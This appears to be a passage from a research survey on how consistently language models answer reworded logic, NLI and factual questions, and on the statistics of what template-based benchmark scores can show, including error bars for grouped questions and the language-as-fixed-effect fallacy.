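| A quantity word made stronger or weaker, such as "all" to "some" | 82 | 84 |
| Key term replaced by a synonym or broader term | 76 | 80 |
| Relevant facts added | 76 | 82 |
| An assumption reversed | 36 | 40 |
| New version written by a language model (average for three models) | 53 | 53 |
| All | 61 | 63 |

When the change to the question was small, many participants predicted that GPT-4 would give the same answer. This works well if a model is mostly consistent, but it can't identify which rewording will change the answer. When the question reversed an assumption, participants did worse than guessing.

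The explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose by only two percentage points, or 14 predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help, but a gain in accuracy this small could be due to chance.

Other results on explanations are mixed. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped people predict a model's news summaries, but that there was much room for improvement with medical suggestions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used language models as predictors instead of people. Two models' ordinary explanations didn't help any of the five predictors. Explanations from versions trained to explain themselves helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because these explanations were specific,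 confident and often wrong.

### Automated predictors

Programs can predict a model's success on individual questions fairly well. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues had a language model rate 16,108 benchmark questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or scientific knowledge each requires. It also rated how hard the answer was to guess. For each of 15 language models, the researchers then trained a program to predict from these ratings which questions the model would get right.

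They compared this with two predictors that used the text of the question directly. The table gives AUC, which here is the chance that a predictor ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong. The averages give more weight to more accurate models.

| Test questions | Ratings | Word vectors | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
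| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Predicting from a model's average accuracy alone would score 0.5, because every question gets the same chance of success. The predictor based on word vectors did no better on new benchmarks. It had presumably learned which words went with success in its training questions, much as NLI classifiers learn which words go with a label.

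The predictor can identify hard problems, but it would probably miss a change in the model's answer caused by wording alone. The ratings mostly describe what a question requires, so two wordings of one problem should get similar ratings and nearly the same prediction.

Language models can also try to predict their own success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested this on 1,140 programming tasks. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* describes a study of exam questions where models, including GPT-5, were barely better than chance at predicting their own success.

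A model's past answers may predict its behaviour better if the model is more capable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes estimating a model's underlying belief from some of its responses, then using that estimate to predict the rest, including responses to differently framed questions and in new subject areas. Accurate predictions required less information about the particular setting for more capable models.

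## Are large language models consistent when problems are reworded?

Large language models usually keep their answer when a logical question is lightly reworded. They are less reliable when the new version adds negations or reverses a condition. On factual questions, even good models often give conflicting answers. Their measured inconsistency also depends on how researchers extract and score the answers.

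### From a label to a written answer

A fine-tuned classifier always gives the same label to the same sentence pair, but a prompted language model writes text, so its answers can vary in more ways.

Large language models can answer the same problem differently when the prompt changes. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on whether the conclusion of a syllogism follows from its two premises. Average accuracy was 82.7% with no worked examples in the prompt and 79.1% with four. Individual results changed more than these averages suggest. In 6,720 comparisons of the two prompts, the models were correct only without the examples in 786 cases and only with them in 546. The result therefore differed in about 20% of comparisons, although some of these differences may be due to random sampling.

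Sampling matters because a language model chooses each word according to probabilities. It divides every candidate word's score by the temperature, a setting the researcher chooses, and then converts the results into probabilities with the softmax function, as a classifier does with its label scores. If two words have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the word with the highest score.

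The researcher also has to turn the model's output into a label. One method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the words "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", and another lets the model write freely and searches the text for an answer. Many newer models reason in writing before answering, which can correct a wrong first guess but also gives them more chances to make a mistake.

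### One logical question in five forms

The NLI paraphrase tests by Verma and colleagues and by Srikanth and colleagues each included one prompted model, a version of GPT-3. Newer studies mostly use logic questions. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 questions and four related versions of each. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined", which correspond closely to the three NLI labels.

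One question gives the rule that rain makes the ground wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. These are three of its other versions:

- **Contrapositive:** the rule becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining."
- **Double negation:** the question becomes "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?"
- **Passive:** the question becomes "Is the ground made wet?"

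The correct answer to all of these is "yes", but the fourth version asks whether the ground is not wet, so its correct answer is "no". Each of the last three columns in the table gives the percentage of questions for which a model got both the original and that column's version right.

| Model | Original right | All five right | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
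| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

Five questions give a model more chances to fail than one, but this doesn't explain the result for GPT-5.4-mini. If it had answered each version correctly 98.9% of the time, with independent errors, it would have got all five right about 95% of the time.

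GPT-5.4-mini failed on the contrapositive in about 80 question families, more than half of the 139 in which it made any mistake. Gu and Chen treat this as a failure to answer equivalent questions alike, and the original rule and its contrapositive are logically equivalent. But the contrapositive version takes an extra step, because the model has to infer that dry ground would contradict the rain. The errors may therefore reflect difficulty with that inference rather than with the wording. The passive version changes little besides the wording, and every model handled it correctly at least 94% of the time.

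A broader test would state the same rule in many ways. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) lists 14 families of templates for one form of inference, including "The cube is yellow if it is little" and "Whenever the cube is little, it is yellow".

### Syllogisms with nonsense words

Poddar and colleagues came closer to changing only the slot words. They made three more versions of each of 40 syllogisms: one with nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", one with the premises in the opposite order, and one with both changes. None of these changes affects whether the conclusion follows. The figures are percentages, averaged over four kinds of prompt and three temperatures.

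| Model | Accuracy | Same answer with nonsense words | Same answer to all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8 | 92.1 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8 | 81.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3 | 75.6 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2 | 92.1 | 75.0 |

Consistency rose with accuracy across the 14 models, except for Llama 3.2 3B. Its published error rates imply that it called only about 9% of the syllogisms valid, and a model that nearly always gives the same answer will look consistent even if it is often wrong.

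Poddar and colleagues also report that most models did better when logic and common sense pointed to the same answer. For Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy was 82.0% when they agreed and 35.2% when they didn't. However, the researchers grouped nonsense conclusions with unbelievable ones. By their counts, a program that always answered "invalid" would score about 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, even though it has no beliefs about the world. This model's gap is therefore poor evidence that its beliefs interfered with its logic.

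### Prompted models on NLI data

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models on the NLI datasets MNLI and Adversarial NLI. They removed whole classes of words or shuffled the word order, rather than paraphrasing the sentences, to see how well a model could do without information that a human reader would need.

Accuracy on intact MNLI pairs ranged from 67% to 89%, compared with 88% for a small fine-tuned RoBERTa. To compare models with different starting points, the researchers calculated how much of each model's advantage over chance remained:

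share retained = (accuracy on altered pairs − chance) / (accuracy on intact pairs − chance)

When all nouns were removed, the seven models that answered directly retained 36% to 70% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI. RoBERTa showed the same contrast.

Memorised test items could explain this, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also used 368 new pairs, with premises from recent Wikipedia pages. All eight models retained more on the new pairs in MNLI's style than on those written without its best-known clues. Prompted models evidently use some of the same clues as fine-tuned classifiers, so a paraphrase that removes a clue could change their answers too, though the experiment did not test that directly.

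Grok 4.7, the only one of the eight models that reasoned before answering, retained 43% on MNLI and 38% on Adversarial NLI. It may rely less on clues specific to MNLI, but the evidence comes from one model tested on 400 pairs per task.

### How much comes from the scoring?

Some of the measured inconsistency comes from the way researchers read the answers. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI pairs, up from 52%. By ordinary accuracy, it retained only 22% of its advantage over chance. The researchers then corrected for the general preference for one label:

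adjusted score = score for a label − average score for that label over all pairs

With the adjusted scores, the model retained 49%. Much of the apparent loss came from a shift towards one label, and the scores still contained information about which pairs were different.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that researchers have greatly overestimated how sensitive models are to prompts. They tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions around each question, leaving the question itself unchanged. The usual scoring method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. With this method, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% on ARC-Challenge's multiple-choice science questions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the model wrote out its answers and another language model judged them, the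 standard deviation was only 0.5 points.

On a set of mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly stable scores, so the remedy doesn't have to be a second language model. Rigid scoring therefore explains much of the variation in average accuracy.

It doesn't explain all changes on individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets. Only 73% of the questions were answered correctly under all 12 versions of the instructions or incorrectly under all 12. On the other 27%, at least one version changed whether the answer was right, even though the models always took the most probable next word. As with fooling rates, one different result in 12 is enough for a question to count, so the chance that a single change of instructions matters is lower than 27%.

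Random variation can also look like sensitivity to wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured it separately by sending each prompt twice. They tested 25 models as judges of other text. In one task, a model had to say whether a statement was true, with the question worded as "Is this statement factually correct?" or, for example, "Is the following statement accurate?" The table gives the percentage of 250 statements on which the result changed:

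| Model | Reworded instruction | Identical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.6 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Llama and DeepSeek seem equally sensitive in the first column, but most of DeepSeek's changes also happened without rewording. All models except Opus ran at a temperature of 0, which evidently doesn't guarantee identical output. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points more than repetition did. This difference can't fully separate the two causes, because when a model's answers already vary on repetition, rewording has less room to lower agreement further.

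The effect of rewording also depends on the number of possible answers. Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points when the models rated summaries from 1 to 5, but by 7.4 points when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the same ratings to "high" and "low".

An earlier version of the benchmark was withdrawn, partly because one template reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated disagreement for every model.

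*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a smaller test in which models compared two responses to each of ten questions, 20 times under each of two equivalent prompts. The majority choice changed between prompts on two questions for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini. Random variation between single answers is a less likely cause because each choice is a majority over 20 runs, but ten questions are too few to estimate how often rewording changes the choice.

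### Evidence from factual and mathematical questions

Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves and again used the most probable output. Besides GSM8K, they used two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and a harder set of mathematics problems, MATH-500. The first figure in the table is the percentage of questions whose original wording gave a different result from the most common one across all versions. The second is the percentage of questions that gave at least two different results across versions.

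| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9 / 29.7 | 9.1 / 21.0 | 3.1 / 15.1 | 4.9 / 7.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 15.0 / 35.5 | 13.7 / 25.8 | 4.1 / 16.5 | 6.2 / 12.3 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 21.8 / 47.2 | 23.1 / 39.2 | 11.4 / 31.7 | 11.9 / 21.5 |

Faghih and colleagues highlight maximums of about 23% and 47% across the 13 models. Both come from very small Qwen models, so they are a poor guide to what users of leading models would see.

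Answers in the two factual datasets can be right, wrong or not attempted. Qwen-3 1.7B was right on only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions, so most of its 47.2% inconsistency rate must come from questions where it answered one wording incorrectly and declined to answer another. This is inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the model had learned the answer and failed to retrieve it.

One attempted remedy was to have the model paraphrase the question before answering it. This mostly led GPT-3.5 to attempt more questions on SimpleQA. Its share of right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

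Searching for difficult paraphrases produces higher failure rates. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword factual questions so that another model would get them wrong. They tested only questions that a model had first answered correctly. On the SimpleQuestions dataset, a single paraphrase led GPT-5 to a wrong answer 9.9% of the time, and at least one of five paraphrases did so 26.0% of the time. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 40.1% and 86.7%.

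If GPT-5's errors had been independent, five attempts would have produced at least one failure on about 41% of the questions. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that the errors were concentrated on a smaller group of fragile questions. Some errors may also be due to faulty paraphrases. A language model checked whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning, but the training rewarded any paraphrase that passed this check and caused an error, even if the checker had missed a subtle change in meaning.

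Stable accuracy is even less informative when a model can't do the task. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) asked seven older models whether sentences from medical abstracts described a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Accuracy differed by at most 1.3 percentage points between original and paraphrased sentences, but it was only between 17% and 33%, and guessing would give 25%.

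The researchers also compared how evenly the models spread their probabilities over the answers, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

With four answers and natural logarithms, the maximum entropy is 1.39. The Pythia models averaged between 1.32 and 1.34, so they spread probability almost evenly across the answers, and their entropy was even higher on paraphrases. Rewording therefore affected their outputs, although their accuracy hardly changed. When the probabilities are this close, a small shift can change which answer is most likely.

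### Do stronger and reasoning models vary less?

Larger and newer models are generally more consistent. Besides the syllogism results, Faghih and colleagues found that larger Qwen-3 models were more accurate and more consistent than smaller ones, and that switching on extended reasoning improved both. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) compared 26 models by release date on high-school statistics questions and found that newer models' answers tended to be more stable. They placed an irrelevant sentence before each question instead of paraphrasing it, and compared 30 sampled answers with and without such sentences.

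Larger models and reasoning models are not always more consistent. *JudgeSense* tested three sizes of Qwen-3, from 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger models were not reliably more stable. In Yu and colleagues' test, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed on 38.1% of single paraphrases from SimpleQuestions, compared with 39.8% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering. On another factual dataset, R1 did slightly worse than V3. Reasoning may help less when the answer depends on recalling a fact.

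*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports lower consistency on two datasets whose questions often require several steps of inference. Some of the study's most consistent models had low accuracy.

Gu and Chen's results are the clearest evidence that reasoning improves consistency in some cases but not others. Asking GPT-5.4-mini to think step by step raised the share of questions it got right in all five versions by only 1.4 points, while setting its built-in reasoning effort to high raised it by 25.1 points. The larger GPT-5.4 gained nothing overall. Its share rose from 50% to 94% on questions with nested negations but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some".

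Gu and Chen attribute the fall to excessive caution. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some", and they counted all of these answers as wrong. Some might be defensible if the test includes inferences from "all" to "some". In modern logic, "all unicorns are white" doesn't imply that some unicorns are white, because there may be no unicorns. A model that reasons more carefully could lose points on such questions for taking this stricter reading. Gu and Chen checked the labels without independent annotators, so a second check of these questions would be useful.

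### Which models have researchers tested?

The newest models in these paraphrase and template tests are GPT-5.4 for logic, GPT-5 for factual questions, and Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for judging text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested Grok 4.7, but only on text with missing or shuffled words. None of the paraphrase tests covers the strongest models of late 2026 or tests current models on reworded MNLI pairs.

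The trend suggests that the strongest models would do better on the existing tests, but GPT-5.4's results on "all" and "some" are a reason not to assume this. New tests would also need harder problems, because the older o4-mini already got all five versions right for 96.9% of Gu and Chen's questions, leaving little room to measure improvement.

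## What can be concluded from a test score for a reasoning skill?

A behavioural test score measures how well a model does on the forms of a problem that the tester wrote down. It supports a claim about the skill in general only if those forms represent the many others in which someone might need the skill. Thousands of examples from a few templates are therefore much weaker evidence than one would expect from their number. Clear failures are easier to interpret, since one is enough to refute a general claim of ability.

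### From passed examples to a skill

The usual argument runs as follows:

1. The model answered these examples correctly.
2. It would therefore answer other examples that need the same skill correctly.
3. So it has the skill.

If "having the skill" means answering correctly whenever a problem calls for it, step 3 follows from step 2. But step 2 follows from step 1 only if the tested examples are representative, because step 1 is an observation and step 2 is a prediction about untested examples. A question about who is taller can involve any names, a true or a false hypothesis, a chain of two comparisons, or an idiom such as "has a few inches on", and a test suite covers only some of these variations.

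Luz de Araujo and Roth give an example of such a gap from the CheckList suite for judging tone. One test checks that a model's answer stays the same when "Mary" becomes "Maria", but no test does this for names of organisations, although it is just as reasonable to expect the same answer there.

Psychologists have long faced this problem with tests of intelligence and personality. They call the trait or ability a test is meant to measure a construct, because it can't be measured directly the way height can. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines the construct validity of an AI benchmark as the degree to which its scores are evidence for claims about the target ability.

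*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks. Scores on different tests of one ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be less closely related to scores on tests of other things (discriminant validity). The simplest mathematical version assumes that

score on test j = constant + λ_j × ability + error

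where λ_j is how strongly test j depends on the ability. If two tests measure the same ability, λ should be positive for both.

The birth-year templates of Tarunesh and colleagues do badly on the first check. Among the templates that use "before" or "after", RoBERTa did best of the three models on the one with true hypotheses and worst on the one with false hypotheses, while BERT did the reverse. If both templates measured the ability to compare years, the same model should have come first on both. Three models are too few for a proper correlation, but a tester who published only one of these templates would have ranked the models confidently without seeing that the other template reverses the order.

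A narrow claim about what a test score shows needs less evidence than a broad one. For example, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics problems, but they ask for more clarity when people use its scores to draw conclusions about logical reasoning.

### Why a failure settles more than a pass

RoBERTa's score of 0% on the false hypotheses shows that it can't work out from two people's years of birth who was born first, even though its scores on the true hypotheses are near-perfect.

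A failure is evidence that a model lacks the skill only if nothing else explains it, such as a wrong official label or an unrelated difficulty in the example. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a particular format, which can itself be difficult for a language model, and they recommend testing such requirements separately. Tarunesh and colleagues' test suite can be used for a similar check. RoBERTa often accepted false statements about which of two cities was nearer, but it could compare numbers of coins, so an inability to compare numbers is not enough to explain these errors.

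Even a failure that can't be explained by anything other than the skill shows only that the model doesn't use the skill reliably. The model may still handle other forms of examples that test the skill, or it may need only a little more training.

How much does a perfect score support? If a model fails a share f of all cases, the chance that it passes n independent ones is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

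f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A thousand correct answers on one template thus limit the failure rate on that template to about 0.3%. But if the question is how many other forms of the problem the model would fail on, n is the number of templates:

| Templates tried, all passed | Largest plausible share of forms that the model fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

These figures assume that the tester picked templates at random from all the ways of posing the problem, but nobody has a list of those ways. Testers probably think of the simplest forms first, in which case the true share could be even higher.

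### A thousand examples from one template

Examples from one template share a sentence pattern and a correct label, and a model's mistakes on them often have the same cause. If a model answers "contradiction" whenever an example contains "not", testing it on a second such example adds almost no information.

For a capability score based on k templates with m examples each, the variance is

variance of the score = σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(km)

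Here σ_b², the between-template variance, measures how much the model's true accuracy differs from one template to another. The within-template variance, σ_w², measures how much individual results vary around the accuracy of their own template. It is the average of p(1 − p) across templates, where p is the model's true accuracy on a template. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar templates would give.

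Generating more examples per template increases m, which shrinks the second term but does not change the first.

RoBERTa's results on the four "respectively" templates, 100%, 49.5%, 0% and 100%, average 62.4%. With 1,000 examples per template, one could calculate the standard error in two ways:

- **Treating all 4,000 examples as independent:** √(0.624 × 0.376 / 4,000) = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points.
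- **Treating the four templates as the sample:** the standard deviation of the four scores is 47.9 points, and 47.9/√4 = 24 points.

The second standard error is about thirty times the first. Four independent examples would also give a standard error of about 24 points, so the other 3,996 add almost no information about the average. If the researchers had generated ten examples per template instead of a thousand, the standard error would have been 24.3 points. To reduce it to 5 points, they would have needed about 92 templates with the same spread.

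The standard error of 24 points is only an illustration. The templates are not a random sample. Tarunesh and colleagues printed them because they found them interesting, and interesting templates probably have unusually different scores. The count of four is also uncertain, because the template with a score of 49.5% evidently mixed two kinds of false statement. Replacing that score with the two separate scores from LoNLI would lower the average to 59.2% and leave the standard error at 24 points.

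The second term of the formula can also be too small, because it assumes that examples within a template are independent. BERT averages 24% on the "but not" template with men's names. The standard error of that average is 1.1 points if all 1,600 examples are independent, but 7.5 points if each of the sixteen professions counts as a single observation.

### How many templates are behind each score?

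The number of templates per capability in the 2021 suite ranges from 2 to 27. The researchers didn't publish every template's score, but the average limits how much the scores can vary, and so how large the standard error can be. The last column gives the largest possible standard error for RoBERTa, in percentage points.

| Capability | Templates | RoBERTa's accuracy (%) | Largest possible standard error |
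|---|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | 17 | 99 | 1 |
| Boolean | 27 | 70 | 9 |
| Temporal | 24 | 61 | 10 |
| Spatial | 8 | 36 | 18 |
| Conditional | 2 | 82 | 18 |
| Relational | 3 | 79 | 21 |

The actual standard errors may not be far below these limits, because RoBERTa's accuracy was below 20% or above 80% on most templates in the suite.

The score for conditionals is an average over only two templates. RoBERTa's 82% could mean 82% on both, or 100% on one and 64% on the other. BERT's 52% could mean 100% on one and 4% on the other. Two templates are too few to conclude that RoBERTa is better at conditionals than at putting events in order. The 99% for presupposition is much more informative, because with an average that high, none of the 17 templates can have scored very low.

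### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists made the same mistake with words. Herbert Clark named it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973, building on a 1964 argument by Coleman. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells the thought experiment behind it.

Suppose people can spell nouns and verbs equally well. One researcher picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them, and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another researcher picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both results can be repeatable with new participants, because one list happened to contain easy nouns and the other easy verbs, but neither result supports a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general.

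In statistics, a fixed effect stays the same whenever someone repeats the experiment, while a random effect depends on which members of a larger population were sampled. Both researchers treated their participants as a sample but treated their word lists as if they were the whole language.

In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) use a cat food trial to illustrate the general problem. A manufacturer serves two recipes for 28 days, one in the morning and one in the evening, and records 56 meals. A standard test suggests some evidence for the second recipe (p = 0.09). But only seven cats took part, one for each day of the week. Cats have their own tastes, so 56 meals eaten by seven cats are weaker evidence about cats in general than 56 meals eaten by 56 cats. In a template test, the templates correspond to the cats and the generated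 examples to the meals.

The error can be large. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson (1976) simulated experiments with no real effect. In extreme cases, tests that allowed only for differences between participants, or only for differences between words, gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended, or at least half the time for a test with an intended rate of 5%.

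According to Barr and colleagues, Clark's paper changed how researchers analyse experiments on language. Researchers were then expected to show that a result holds across both participants and words, and many now use mixed-effects models, which account for both at once. But Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found that brain-imaging researchers still analysed their data in a way that technically limited their conclusions to the exact pictures or words they had used.

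NLI tests can also involve both kinds of sampling. A claim about BERT in general, rather than about one downloaded copy, also requires testing a sample of copies, as McCoy and colleagues' experiment with a hundred copies showed.

### Can GPT-4 count?

Ball and colleagues applied Clark's argument to GPT-4, now an old model. They asked it how many times a word appeared in a list that repeated two different words, and then varied details that shouldn't matter. Each figure in the table is the percentage of correct answers in 500 trials.

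| List length | "Mango" and "peach" | "Airedale" and "aspidistra" | About 70% "mango" | List placed before the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0 | 91.2 | 70.2 | 96.6 |
| 20 | 48.2 | 29.6 | 30.8 | 76.2 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 43.6 |

For lists of 20, accuracy was 48.2%, with a usual 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points. Moving the list in front of the question raised accuracy by 28 points. Ball and colleagues conclude that the usual margin is only a lower bound, because it accounts for the choice of lists but not the choice of wording or words.

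It was also hard to guess which changes would help. Attaching a person's name to each of 21 numbers lowered GPT-4's accuracy at sorting them from 88.3% to 15.0%, but raised its accuracy at finding the median from 35.9% to 65.6%.

The researchers don't give a yes-or-no answer to whether GPT-4 can count, because its accuracy varied too much with the phrasing. They used short, direct prompts that didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, and picked tasks that may be especially hard for transformers, so the size of these effects may differ on other tasks or newer models. But they argue that anyone who wants to ignore such variation should first show that it is small.

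### Error bars for grouped questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating benchmark questions as a sample from a much larger imaginary population of questions. If the questions come in related groups, called clusters, the variance of the average score is

clustered variance = (1/n²) × sum over clusters of (sum of deviations in the cluster)²

where n is the number of questions and a deviation is the difference between one question's score and the overall average. If a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, the deviations within a group add up instead of cancelling out. Miller compared this with the ordinary calculation on real results from Anthropic's models. The standard errors are in points:

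| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about shared passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (questions about shared passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (problems in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

Miller recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions. For a template suite, that would mean writing "4,000 examples from 4 templates". The clustered formula gives 21 points for RoBERTa's "respectively" score, less than 24 because it lacks the usual correction for small samples.

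Whether such an error bar is appropriate depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) presents statistical methods developed at NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalised accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

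These methods are still uncommon. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 17.1% chose at least some of their questions by random sampling. The percentages are approximate because the reviewers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale similar to kappa) on the 46 papers they reviewed twice.

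### What template tests are good for

Template tests are still useful for finding faults, which was their original purpose and doesn't require representative examples. Luz de Araujo and Roth point out that an ordinary test set may measure average performance well but gives little information about the worst cases. A tester who suspects a problem with "respectively" can write one template in a few minutes and check a handful of examples. If a model's accuracy on a template is only 20%, its chance of getting at least eight out of ten independent examples right is less than 1 in 10,000.

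A fixed suite can also compare models more precisely than it can measure either of them. If models A and B answer the same questions,

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is large when both models tend to get the same questions wrong, and subtracting it removes much of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Miller therefore recommends analysing the difference between the models' scores on each question.

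On the 2021 suite, RoBERTa averages 71.2% and BERT 59.5% when each of the 17 capabilities counts equally, a difference of 11.7 points. If we treat the capabilities as the sample and the two averages as independent, the standard error of the difference is 6.6 points, so RoBERTa's lead could plausibly be chance. If we instead calculate it from the difference on each capability, the standard error falls to 2.9 points, about a quarter of the lead. RoBERTa scores higher than BERT on 15 capabilities, the same on negation and lower on spatial reasoning.

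Neither the capabilities nor the templates are a random sample. But the four classifiers tested on both the 2021 suite and LoNLI ranked in the same order on both, even though some capability scores changed drastically. This is some evidence that such suites are more reliable for ranking models than for measuring skills.

### Ways of reporting a score

The choice of summary can completely change the impression a result gives, as RoBERTa's four "respectively" templates show:

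| What the tester reports | RoBERTa's result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 62.4% | Depends on the mix of templates |
| Accuracy per template | 100%, 49.5%, 0%, 100% | Hard to take in for a large suite |
| Worst template | 0% | A single faulty template can decide it |
| Share of premises with all four hypotheses right | 0% | Gets stricter with every added hypothesis |

Accuracy per template is the most informative of these measures. Readers can calculate the others from it, except the last, which usually also requires the individual answers. Here the last measure must be 0%, because RoBERTa never got the third kind of hypothesis right. For a suite of 194 templates, a complete list is better as an appendix than as the main result, since the students in Tarunesh and colleagues' pilot study could do little with a hundred template scores.

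The worst template's score is useful if a single kind of failure would be serious. However, adding templates to a suite can only lower this score or leave it unchanged, so it is a poor basis for comparing suites of different sizes. It is also misleading when labels are disputed, because the templates that appear in the 2021 suite with two different labels would give even a flawless reasoner a low minimum. The share of templates on which a model exceeds 80% is less sensitive to one bad template.

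Test results should include consistency as well as accuracy, because models can behave differently on two tests even when their average accuracy is the same. NIST gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, where a group of language models averaged about 83% both on questions about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models' results on any single question were more consistent for the tables than for the arguments. In *NIST benchmark reliability*, Princeton University researchers argue that accuracy is necessary but insufficient, citing preliminary results for 14 leading models on twelve measures of reliability. For reworded problems, testers can report the consistency measure P_C alongside accuracy.

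Bean and colleagues recommend including rephrased questions in benchmarks from the start and keeping some test items back, in case the published ones end up in training data. For template suites, holding back whole templates is safer than holding back single examples. Luz de Araujo and Roth use held-out behaviours as a stand-in for everything the suite doesn't cover. This is imperfect because the same people usually write both the held-out templates and the others, and may overlook the same things in both. Templates written by a separate team would be a stronger test.
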